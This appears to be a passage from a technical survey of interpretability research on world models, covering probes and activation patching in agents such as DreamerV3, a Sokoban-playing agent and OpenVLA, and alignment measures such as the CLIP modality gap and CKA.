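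A model's predicted change in activation can be similar to the real change overall but wrong about speed. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first describing the legs and the second the speed. An action changes it by (6, 1), but the model predicts a change of (6, −2). The cosine similarity is 0.88, yet the predicted change in speed is twice as large as the real one and has the wrong sign. If the model gets this sign right for some actions and wrong for others, its predicted changes in speed may have no overall relation to the real ones.

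The excess size roughly accounts for the scores. Let the real effects have a typical size of 1, and let the predicted effects be $g$ times as large and unrelated to them. The average squared error is then $1 + g^2$, compared with 1 for predicting no effect, so

$$R^2 = 1 - (1 + g^2) = -g^2.$$

With $g$ between 1.7 and 2.6, this gives scores between −2.9 and −6.8, close to those that Vakalis measured.

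### How general the failure is

Vakalis repeated the audit on five PreJEPA models, which predict the future output of a pretrained image network, and on LeWorldModel in a second task, Finger Spin, where a simulated finger spins a hinged object.

| Model and task | Current value ($R^2$) | Real effects ($R^2$) | Imagined effects ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, Cheetah | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
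| PreJEPA, Cheetah | passed | about 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| LeWorldModel, Finger Spin | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

None of the PreJEPA models showed the severe failure, but they were hardly better than guessing that actions have no effect. They shrank the effects of actions towards zero, while LeWorldModel on Cheetah exaggerated them and got their direction wrong. On Finger Spin, three copies of LeWorldModel differed only in their random starting point. One failed badly, and the other two got part of the effect right. For every model in the table, the probe was less accurate on the imagined outcomes than on the real ones.

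The second gate is a weak point in the Cheetah result, because the probe could barely detect the effects of actions even in real outcomes. The probe also learned to read speed only from encodings of real frames, so it will misread imagined states if they encode speed differently. Finger Spin is better evidence that imagination loses something, because the probe detected the real effects there quite well. The audit is also often inconclusive. When Vakalis applied a version of it to three copies of TD-MPC2, a planning agent, all three failed one of the first two gates.

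Standard performance measures may not expose this kind of fault. Vakalis compared five sizes of TD-MPC2 on Cheetah using a simpler test of how well a model predicts physical variables under given actions. The models' errors in predicting rewards were all small, between 0.03 and 0.09. But the larger their errors on the physical variables, the lower their task scores, with a rank correlation of −0.90. The largest model was among the best at predicting rewards but the worst at predicting physical variables, and its task performance collapsed. Five related models on one task are too few to establish a rule.

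On the same simpler test, LeWorldModel's error was less than half of TD-MPC2's (0.38 against 0.84), even though its imagined action effects were poor. A runner's momentum determines much of what happens over the next five steps, so a model can predict the outcome fairly well and still get the action's contribution wrong.

### Where to read DreamerV3's state

In DreamerV3, the result of the first gate depends on which part of the posterior state the probe reads. The encoder gives a score, called a logit, to every category of each discrete variable, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The model then samples one category per variable from these probabilities to form $z_t$.

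Vakalis fitted probes at six places in four versions of the model. Only the centred logits passed in all four. The probabilities passed in two. The drawn categories, the most likely categories, the memory $h_t$, and $h_t$ together with the drawn categories failed in every version. Using up to 1,024 draws instead of one didn't solve the problem.

Drawing a category should lose some information. If the encoder gives a category a 60% chance in one frame and a 90% chance in another, the model will usually draw that category both times, and a probe given only the draw can't tell the frames apart. Converting logits into probabilities also makes extreme values harder to distinguish. Probabilities of 99.9% and 99.99% are nearly identical inputs to a linear probe, but the corresponding logits for a two-way choice differ by 2.3. The memory has a different limitation, since the model computes $h_t$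 before it receives the current image.

The rest of DreamerV3 receives the drawn categories and the memory, not the logits. The probe therefore works best on values that the policy and the next memory update never read directly. The drawn categories may still contain the information, because failing a gate only means that the probe's accuracy fell short of a threshold. But a readout from the logits could easily overstate what the agent has available when it acts. Vakalis didn't test whether DreamerV3 imagines the effects of actions correctly.

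### An obstacle that fades

*The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (Kwon, Delavari and colleagues, 2026) directly compares posterior and prior states in an agent that drives a car in the CARLA simulator. The agent's latent state has the same two parts as Dreamer's, but the agent chooses its actions by planning. At each decision it imagines 500 action sequences of up to 15 steps each, then refines the best of them over several rounds.

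The researchers trained a small detector to detect obstacles ahead from the latent state. Unlike an ordinary probe, it was part of the world model's training, which pushed the posterior to encode obstacles. They then collected 100 driving sequences with an obstacle and 100 without, computed the posterior state at the frame where the car encountered the obstacle, and let the model imagine the next 15 steps under the agent's planned actions. They applied the same detector to the posterior state and the imagined steps.

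AUC is the probability that the detector gives a higher score to a random state with an obstacle than to a random state without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The detector's AUC was 0.85 on posterior states, 0.79 after one imagined step and 0.71 after 15. The gap between its average scores for the two kinds of state shrank by 57%, with nearly half of that loss in the first step.

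The car avoided all 28 obstacles when the researchers gave it the obstacles' true coordinates and several hand-written aids for steering around them. Without this help, it avoided none. Kwon and colleagues argue that the obstacle signal left in imagination was too weak to guide the planner. That is plausible, but they removed six aids at once and didn't test whether restoring the signal in imagination would have made the car swerve.

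It is also unclear how much of the decline in AUC reflects lost information. The detector learned only from posterior states, so it might miss the obstacle in prior states that do contain it. The researchers reply that a fixed mismatch would cause a single drop instead of a steady decline, but the mismatch could grow as imagined states drift further from the detector's training data. They also had no labels for the imagined frames. In some rollouts the car may have already passed or steered away from the obstacle, and a lower score would then be correct. Training a detector on labelled imagined states would help settle this. All the results come from one training run of one model, and a different random seed might produce a larger or smaller gap.

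A common way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to train several predictors and measure how much they disagree. In this car, disagreement among five predictors gave the planner no warning that anything was wrong. It separated rollouts with obstacles from those without at an AUC of only 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers suggest that the predictors still agree because they all lose the obstacle in the same way. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in Dreamer's type of model. Long rollouts drifted towards familiar latent states, where disagreement fell even as the predictions moved further from what really happened. Vakalis found that disagreement in the PreJEPA models tracked error when the actions resembled those of a trained policy (rank correlation 0.68), but not when they were random (0.03).

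Some models preserve the relevant information better. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) examines two robot models that predict the consequences of a candidate action. A linear readout of the imagined future ranked candidates about as well as the same readout of the real future, within a margin of 0.15 set in advance. That margin is loose for one model, whose readout reached a correlation of only 0.16. The paper attributes the main fault to a later component, which scores each imagined future and loses information that the predicted frames still contain.

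### Whether a correction lasts

If an imagined state is wrong, researchers can correct it and see whether the later predictions improve. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with DreamerV3, DIAMOND and STORM, which predicts latent states with a transformer. They used the survival game Crafter, the platform game CoinRun, and Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In each test, they changed the model's activations for one prediction, then let the model continue without further changes.

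Let $q^m(h)$ be the quality of the prediction $h$ steps after an edit by method $m$, and $q^0(h)$ the quality without an edit. Both rollouts use the same actions and the same random noise. Leaving out an adjustment for frames that can't be scored, the two measures are

$$\text{immediate gain} = \mathbb{E}\left[q^m(0) - q^0(0)\right],$$

$$\text{sustained gain} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{8}\sum_{h=1}^{8}\left(q^m(h) - q^0(h)\right)\right].$$

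The main edit, a form of activation patching, replaces the activation behind an imagined prediction with one the model computes from real observations. In DreamerV3 and STORM, it overwrites the prior's logits with the posterior's for one step.

In one CoinRun rollout, STORM's unedited prediction got 72.2% of the terrain right. Patching raised this to 96.4%, an immediate gain of 24.2 percentage points. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% with the patch and 61.3% without it, so 8.7 points of the gain remained. The sustained gain, which is the average over the eight steps, was 14.7 points. Yao and colleagues chose this example because it shows a clear repair followed by a decline, and its gains are far above STORM's average on CoinRun.

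They compared patching with ten "fitted editors". These receive a description of what the real frame shows, such as the cart's position, but not the activation the model would compute from that frame, so they have to infer a suitable change from training examples. Some use a probe's directions, while others learn the correction with a small network. The table gives average gains in percentage points, which are comparable only within a task.

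| Model | Task | Patching, immediate gain | Patching, sustained gain | Best fitted editor, sustained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 | 0.31 |
| DIAMOND | Cartpole | 5.97 | 9.01 | 0.32 |
| DIAMOND | CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 | 2.25 |
| DreamerV3 | Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.32 |
| DreamerV3 | Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 3.22 |
| DreamerV3 | CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.38 |
| STORM | Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 | 2.06 |
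| STORM | Cartpole | 12.05 | 8.90 | 0.66 |
| STORM | CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 | 0.44 |

Patching produced a lasting benefit in all nine cases, so each model can use a good correction where the researchers intervened. The fitted editors rarely produced such a correction. The editor that works by inverting a probe had a sustained gain of 2.06 points for STORM on Crafter, but its effect in the other eight cases was between −0.13 and 0.21. A direction that works for decoding a variable may therefore work poorly for changing it. A shortage of data probably explains some of the failures, since the editors had only 15 to 36 training events per task. In 25 of the 90 combinations of editor, model and task, the editor helped on the validation data but did harm on the test data.

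A fitted editor beat patching in only one case, when LoReFT was applied to DreamerV3 on Cartpole. LoReFT learns a change that brings the predicted image closer to the real one. Its gain was just as large, at 3.22 points, when the researchers set it to leave the content of the predicted image unchanged, so it was apparently offsetting a general flaw in the model's predictions instead of correcting a particular mistake. An edit can therefore improve a rollout without showing what the model got wrong in that frame.

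Training LoReFT on the four frames after the edit, instead of on the edited frame, improved its sustained gain in five of the nine cases. For DIAMOND, the gain rose from 0.32 to 3.24 points on Cartpole but fell from 0.39 to −1.17 on CoinRun.

Yao and colleagues also traced how corrections persist. One step after the edit, they returned a single component of the state to its unedited value and measured the benefit that remained over steps 9 to 24. With DIAMOND on Crafter, patching alone gave a benefit of 5.43 points over those steps. Restoring the newest generated frame reduced the benefit to 0.01, while restoring the three earlier frames reduced it only to 5.40. With STORM on Cartpole, restoring either the latest latent state or the transformer's stored history removed about half of the benefit.

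For DreamerV3 on Cartpole, LoReFT's benefit over the same steps was 4.75 points. It was still 4.74 after the researchers restored the drawn categories, but only 0.20 after they restored the memory $h$. The correction entered through the logits of $z$, and within one step the memory carried nearly all of it. Vakalis's probes failed to find the current state in this same memory. The two studies used different measures, so their results aren't exactly comparable, but a component that a linear probe can't read well may still determine what the model predicts next.

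## Agents without a separate simulator: reading policies from behaviour and activations

In Dreamer, the world model is a separate network, so researchers know where to look for it. Many other agents, known as model-free agents, have only a policy that turns observations and goals directly into actions. Such an agent may still have learned how its environment works, and researchers have looked for evidence of this in its choices and activations.

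### What an agent's choices reveal

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that is good at enough different goals must have learned how its environment works. They also show how to recover this knowledge from the agent's choices. They define a world model as an estimate of the transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

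The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules. The agent observes the full state and can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

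Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 70% of the time, and researchers want to recover that figure. They offer the robot two goals, each involving ten pushes from the same starting position. The first is for the door to open at most $r$ times, and the second is for it to open more than $r$ times. Before it starts, the robot must press one of two buttons to commit to a goal. When $r$ is 6, the chance of more than six openings is 65%, so a competent robot picks the second goal. When $r$ is 7, the chance of at most seven openings is 62%, so the robot switches to the first. The switch comes at the median number of openings, 7 out of 10, which gives an estimate of about 0.7. More pushes would give a finer estimate.

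The error in the recovered probability $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and goals with up to 201 sub-goals, the error bound is about 0.07, even if the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent. So an unreliable agent must still encode accurate probabilities if it can pursue long enough goals. The exception is rare events, where a small error can be large relative to the true probability.

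Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities if it pursues only immediate outcomes. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach the desired state, but not how likely that action is to work.

They also tried the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the proof's assumption. The average error still shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents mastered longer goals.

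The theorem applies only to fully observed environments, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to lift that restriction. It also shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan, as Richens and colleagues state. A table listing the best action for every goal would satisfy the theorem but, like the lookup table for noughts and crosses, would hardly count as a world model.

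The procedure also recovers the true probabilities, so its result is accurate but may not be faithful to the agent's own model. Richens and colleagues show that it would return the agent's model, including its mistakes, if the agent acted nearly optimally according to that model. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model.

### One record of behaviour, two possible models

Predicting what an agent will do is harder when its environment changes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an agent that uses a world model to choose its actions. They assume that the agent correctly predicts the effect of every decision in its training environment, and ask what an observer can then infer about its decisions in other environments.

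In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure. The observer wants to know which treatment it will choose for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues write down two models that the AI might have, and their equations give these rates of good outcomes:

| The AI's model | Usual patients, treatment 0 | Usual patients, treatment 1 | With the second drug, treatment 0 | With the second drug, treatment 1 |
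|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| Model B | 40% | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit everything the observer has seen, but the AI would choose treatment 1 under model A and treatment 0 under model B.

Among the usual patients, 40% already have the blood pressure that the second drug produces, so the observer knows how the treatments work for them. Treatment 1 helps all of them and treatment 0 helps half. The observer doesn't know what would happen to the other 60% if their blood pressure changed, so treatment 1 could help anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients on the second drug, and treatment 0 anywhere from 20% to 80%. For changes of this kind, Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can rule out a decision only if its best case is worse than another decision's worst case. Here the ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

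This limits what behavioural tests can establish before an agent enters a new environment. It doesn't contradict the theorem about general agents, which concerns new goals in a familiar environment. Bellot and colleagues also show that behaviour alone can't reveal whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair or harmful. Activations provide additional evidence.

### Finding and changing a plan in Sokoban

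Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a model-free agent that learned the game by trial and error. The agent's memory has three layers, each an 8-by-8 grid that matches the board and holds 32 numbers per square. The agent updates this memory three times before every move.

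The probes in this study predict the agent's future actions rather than the current board. For each square, one probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and another predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can also predict "never". The researchers took the labels from what the agent later did. The probes read only the 32 numbers for their own square, yet did far better than probes that read the board itself.

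The directions decoded across the whole board usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In the researchers' examples, routes grew both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a short route that was blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plan became a better predictor of its later actions.

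They then tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, for either the agent or a box, where the agent normally chose the short one. At squares along the short route, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the agent's memory. At the start of the long route, they added the probe's direction for the move onto that route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size in random directions.

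| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effects of the random edits varied widely, but the comparison is still useful. The researchers marked only the beginning of the long route, so the agent had to work out most of it itself. The plan that the probes decode therefore affects behaviour over a whole episode.

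This is good evidence that the agent causally uses a plan, but weaker evidence that it has a general model of how Sokoban works. The probes decode what the agent will do and where the boxes will go, but they don't test whether it can predict the outcome of moves it doesn't plan to make. The evidence that it compares alternative plans comes mainly from individual examples. The design of its memory may also make this kind of planning unusually easy to learn. Bush and colleagues report similar signs in a simplified Pac-Man game and in another type of network, but they leave open whether agents generally learn to plan like this.

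### How a robot model turns images into movements

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction, such as "put eggplant into pot", and outputs robot actions. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a widely studied VLA built from a language model with seven billion weights.

OpenVLA divides the camera image into 256 patches. Two image networks compute a list of numbers for each patch, and a small network converts these lists into the format of the language model's word inputs. The language model processes the image and the instruction together, and outputs codes for seven numbers instead of words. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) explains that these numbers specify a change in the position and orientation of the robot's hand. Each code stands for one of 256 steps within the range of movements seen in training. For example, if sideways movements usually ranged from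 2 cm left to 2 cm right, each step would be about 0.16 mm. After the robot moves, the model receives a new image and repeats the process.

OpenVLA learned from 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations. Given an image and an instruction, it learned to predict the codes for the recorded action, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. It did not learn from rewards or from trying out actions.

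According to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), Octo, another VLA, uses a much smaller, purpose-built network and generates its actions by diffusion, the method DIAMOND uses for images.

### Does OpenVLA anticipate what will change?

In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) looked for a world model in OpenVLA. They trained probes on its activations to predict how the scene would change. Decoding the present scene would be weak evidence of a world model, because the camera image already shows most of that scene.

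They averaged the model's numbers for the image patches into a single list, called an embedding, and subtracted the present embedding $e_t$ from the one $K$ steps later:

$$\Delta e_{t\to t+K} = e_{t+K} - e_t.$$

The probes predicted this difference from the activations at time $t$. The data came from 400 episodes of simulated tasks, 100 from each of the four parts of the LIBERO benchmark. The best probes' $R^2$ on new data rose with the length of the interval:

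| Steps ahead ($K$) | Lowest $R^2$ across the four parts | Highest $R^2$ across the four parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 30 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

The main baseline was a probe trained only on the current embedding, since the current image may already suggest what will happen next. Probes with access to the activations did better than this baseline at every interval in all four parts, and most of the confidence intervals didn't overlap. But in 12 of the 16 cases, the best probe used both the embedding and the activations, so these results show only that the activations add some useful information.

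Molinari and colleagues also shuffled the labels of all 123 probes that had scored above zero, and none could predict the shuffled labels. This rules out chance, but not other explanations for the scores.

The study concludes that OpenVLA has an internal world model, but a simpler explanation is that the probe might predict changes in the scene by reading the action the model is about to take. A policy has to compute its next action, and a moving arm accounts for much of what changes in these scenes. A better baseline would combine the current embedding with the instruction and the chosen action. The study also didn't change anything inside the network, so it doesn't show that OpenVLA causally uses this information.

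The study's account of OpenVLA's training is also misleading. It says that OpenVLA developed its world model "through policy-based RL" (reinforcement learning), which normally means learning from rewards. It mentions that OpenVLA copied demonstrations, but counts this as a special case of reinforcement learning. The original OpenVLA paper describes only training to predict recorded actions, and *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) gives the same account. So if the result holds up, it is evidence about what a model can learn by imitation. The theorem about general agents doesn't apply here, because one camera image doesn't show the full state of a room.

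### Steering movements and predicting failures

In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues found that linear probes on OpenVLA poorly separated features of the robot's behaviour, such as how far the hand moves. This is some evidence against the simpler explanation of the earlier OpenVLA result, in which linear probes did best. But the two studies measured different things, and a probe could still pick up part of the coming action.

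Buurmeijer and colleagues could easily decode the same features from π0.5, a VLA that combines a transformer with a separate component for generating actions. They could also steer it by adding small linear corrections to its activations while the robot continued its task, so the decoded features affect its movements. But steering a movement doesn't show that the model represents the objects around it, because the edit may act on a command that the model has already computed.

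In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla tested whether activations could predict when π0.5 would fail at LIBERO tasks. The most useful signal was a probe's confidence about the direction of the robot's next movement. The model's attention to different parts of the image also helped, while probes for whether the gripper was open or closed were less useful. A comparison with baseline probes trained on random labels showed that meaningful direction labels were important for the signal. An operator could use such a signal to decide when to stop the robot, but it wouldn't explain the failure.

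### Present but not remembered

OpenVLA receives only the current image. Some other VLAs also receive earlier ones, which should help when an object disappears from view. *Present but Not Remembered* (Liao and Cao, 2026) tests what three such models do with earlier images. Two are different sizes of Octo, which receive the previous and current frames, and the third is CronusVLA, which stores a summary of each past frame. The study used 250 pairs of frames from recorded robot tasks and measured the models' proposed actions without executing them on a robot.

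They first trained linear probes to decode the previous frame. In the smaller Octo, these reached an $R^2$ of 0.398 at best. But consecutive frames look much alike, so a probe could do this using only information that is also in the current frame. Liao and Cao therefore predicted the previous frame $s_{t-1}$ from the current one, subtracted this prediction $\hat s_{t-1\mid t}$, and trained probes on the remainder:

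$$A_4 = R^2\left(\text{probe},\; s_{t-1}-\hat s_{t-1\mid t}\right).$$

The best of 81 versions of this probe scored only 0.019 on the smaller Octo. The best score on the larger Octo was 0.015, and CronusVLA scored −0.011. Almost everything the probes could decode about the past was also available from the present.

These scores measure only what a linear probe can recover about the previous image. A model might also encode more abstract information, such as which steps of a task it has finished, and Liao and Cao acknowledge that their probes could miss this.

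Next, they used activation patching to test whether the past affects the action. They replaced the smaller Octo's activations for the previous frame with activations from another episode and measured how much the proposed action changed. Because Octo's actions are partly random, they subtracted the change they saw when they swapped in the original activations. They ran this test both with the normal current frame and with that frame blacked out.

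| Layer | Decoding the previous frame ($R^2$) | Effect of the swap, normal frame | Effect of the swap, black frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.022 | 0.356 | 0.481 |
| 2 | 0.365 | 0.271 | 0.361 |
| 4 | 0.398 | 0.087 | 0.141 |
| 6 | 0.367 | 0.045 | 0.040 |
| 8 | 0.332 | 0.019 | 0.027 |
| 11 | 0.305 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Up to layer 4, the swap had a larger effect when the current frame was black. From layer 6 on, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the previous frame was still decodable. Liao and Cao also blocked the part of the network that produces the action from attending to the previous frame. This gave a similar pattern, with a large drop at layer 6 and a small effect afterwards.

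They conclude that Octo uses the past only when the present is unavailable. But in their own figures, the swap at layer 0 had about three-quarters as much effect with a normal frame as with a black one, so the past influenced the action in both conditions. The drop in effect in later layers doesn't prove that the model has discarded the past either, because earlier layers may already have copied the relevant information to other positions.

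Hiding only part of the current frame, or blurring it, did not significantly increase Octo's reliance on the previous frame. The cup behind the box is a similar case, because the camera still shows most of the scene. The previous frame would be most useful there, but there is no sign that Octo would rely on it more than usual.

In CronusVLA, by contrast, the effect of a swap fell from 0.050 with a normal frame to 0.036 with a black one, so the model seems to use the past routinely instead of as a backup. The two models' effects are on different scales, so only the direction of the change is comparable.

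Liao and Cao then tested whether they could steer the models by inserting a particular past. In CronusVLA, inserting the history of another episode moved the action towards that episode's action, by 0.167 more than a random history did. In Octo, a similar insertion had a small effect in the right direction (0.069, on a different comparison), but three more demanding tests failed:

- With the current frame blacked out, inserting the correct previous frame didn't bring back the normal action. This test is weak, because the blackout had left the previous frame in place, so the insertion may have added nothing new.
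- When the current frame was ambiguous, inserting a past that should have settled the matter had no reliable effect.
- A linear probe could tell previous-frame activations from current-frame ones perfectly. But pushing the current frame's activations along that probe's direction didn't make Octo rely more on the past than a random push of the same size.

Liao and Cao suggest that the training data explain why these models store so little about the past. In most demonstrations, the current image is enough to choose the next action, so storing information from earlier images would help a model little. Only three of their 250 pairs contained even a possible natural occlusion.

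A model built to remember behaves differently. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) gives a VLA video of earlier events and tests it on tasks that depend on them. In one task, the robot had to remember a colour. It chose the wrong colour when the researchers masked the frames that had shown the right one, but masking irrelevant frames changed nothing. In another, it had to find a red block hidden under one of several covers. When the researchers swapped in a video of the block being hidden under a different cover, the robot chose that cover. When the replacement video showed the original cover being used, its choice didn't change.

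## How text and image spaces are aligned, and what alignment scores measure

A VLA has to connect words such as "red block" with what its camera shows. Researchers often study this connection in simpler systems that only match captions to images. The best-known example is CLIP, released in 2021. One of its networks encodes images and another encodes text, and both produce embeddings (lists of numbers) of the same length. Images and captions therefore share a latent space, so researchers can measure how close a picture is to a sentence.

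Alignment scores measure quite specific things, and two networks can score high while still differing a lot in how they represent the world. Some researchers use such scores to argue that even networks trained separately, one on text and one on images, are approaching a common representation. If they are right, a readout built for one modality might also work for another.

### Training two encoders to agree

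CLIP trains on batches of images with their captions. For each image, it has to pick out the right caption from all the captions in the batch, and for each caption the right image. This is called contrastive training. Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, give the loss (the quantity that training reduces). For matching images to captions, it is

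$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_j$ is the embedding of caption $j$, and $N$ is the number of pairs in the batch. All embeddings have length 1, so $x_i\cdot y_j$ is their cosine similarity. The fraction is a softmax, as in the Othello probes, and gives the probability that the model assigns to the right caption. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect that probability. CLIP averages this loss with the equivalent one for matching captions to images.

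The loss depends on how much more similar the right caption is than the wrong ones. If every caption became less similar to an image by the same amount, the loss for that image wouldn't change. Matching pairs can therefore rank first without being close together, as in this invented example with three-number embeddings:

| Item | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Photo of a cup | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |
| Caption "a cup" | (0.6, 0, −0.8) |
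| Photo of a door | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| Caption "a door" | (0, 0.6, −0.8) |

The first two numbers describe the object, and the third only separates photos from captions. The cup photo has a similarity of −0.28 with its own caption and −0.64 with the door's caption. With a temperature of 0.05, the cup's caption gets 99.9% of the probability, so training has little left to correct. Yet the cup photo is much closer to the door photo, with a similarity of 0.64, than to its own caption.

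Real embeddings show a similar pattern. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Yi, Douady and Chen, 2025) found that CLIP's embeddings of a standard set of captioned photos were more similar within each modality than between the two.

### The modality gap

This separation between image and text embeddings is the modality gap. The usual measure is the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding:

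$$\text{gap} = \left\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i \right\rVert.$$

In the example above it is 1.6. Yi and colleagues instead use the angle between the two averages.

Two sets of points can have the same average and still be paired wrongly, so a gap of zero doesn't prove that matching items coincide. Suppose the cup photo is at (1, 0) and the door photo is at (−1, 0), while the caption "a cup" is at (−1, 0) and "a door" is at (1, 0). Both averages are (0, 0), so the gap is zero, but each photo is at the same point as the wrong caption. Grassucci and colleagues therefore also report the average cosine similarity of the true pairs, which is −1 in this example and would be 1 if the true pairs coincided.

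There are several competing explanations for the gap:

- An untrained encoder maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. The image and text encoders start with different cones, and training fails to bring them together. Liang and colleagues, who first described the gap in 2022, gave this explanation.
- The contrastive loss creates the gap. It pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart, and training can get stuck where these forces balance. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which moving the two clusters towards each other increased the loss.
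- Some training images have the wrong captions, and CLIP adjusts its temperature as it learns. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) attributes this explanation to an analysis of how the embeddings move during training.
- Other researchers blame insufficient training, or a mismatch in the information that images and captions contain.
- The embeddings of each modality fill only some of the available dimensions, and the two modalities use different ones.

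Yi and colleagues argue for the last explanation. They prove that, with unlimited data and the loss at its minimum, each image would coincide with its caption and the gap would be zero. The gap would still close if each modality had to stay within a cone, but it would persist if the images and captions lay in two different flat subspaces. Its size would then be the smallest possible angle between them. CLIP's embeddings do leave some dimensions unused.

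This is a strong argument that the loss doesn't require a gap, but the theorems describe the end of ideal training. Real training might get stuck before that point, and the theorems don't explain why the embeddings collapse into different subspaces. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss*, from July 2026, still finds no satisfactory account of how the gap arises.

How much the gap matters is also unclear. Grassucci and colleagues argue that it has little effect on retrieval, where the right caption only has to rank first, but harms clustering, where all cat photos and cat captions should form one group. They also cite one earlier study arguing that closing the gap may help retrieval and another finding that models with larger gaps performed slightly better. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), the gap mostly shrank as the encoders grew, but performance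 on new tasks didn't follow the same pattern. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that no single consequence or remedy applies to every task. The size of the gap is therefore poor evidence of how well a model relates images and text.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

CLIP's text and image encoders are aligned because they are trained to be. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that even networks trained separately converge on a common representation of the world as they grow and learn from more data, whichever modality they learn from. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and text are both shadows of the same world.

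Huh and colleagues tested this by feeding 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and their captions to language models. They found that stronger language models were more closely aligned with the vision models.

Separately trained models have embeddings of different lengths, and their axes have no common meaning, so nobody can compare a photo's embedding with a caption's directly. What researchers can compare is how each model arranges the whole collection. One common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) define in a survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*. Let $K$ be a table of the inner products between every pair of items in one model, and $L$ the same table for the other. Centring the tables gives $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, and

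$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde K)\,\mathrm{tr}(\tilde L\tilde L)}},$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the entries on a table's diagonal. CKA treats each centred table as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine similarity of the two lists. A score of 1 means that the tables match up to a constant factor. Rotating a model's whole space or making it uniformly larger doesn't affect the score.

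Huh and colleagues relied mainly on another measure, mutual k-nearest-neighbour agreement. For each item, one lists its $k$ nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many appear on both lists. If $\mathcal{N}_k^A(i)$ and $\mathcal{N}_k^B(i)$ are the two lists for item $i$, the score for $n$ items is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\left|\mathcal{N}_k^A(i)\cap\mathcal{N}_k^B(i)\right|}{k}.$$

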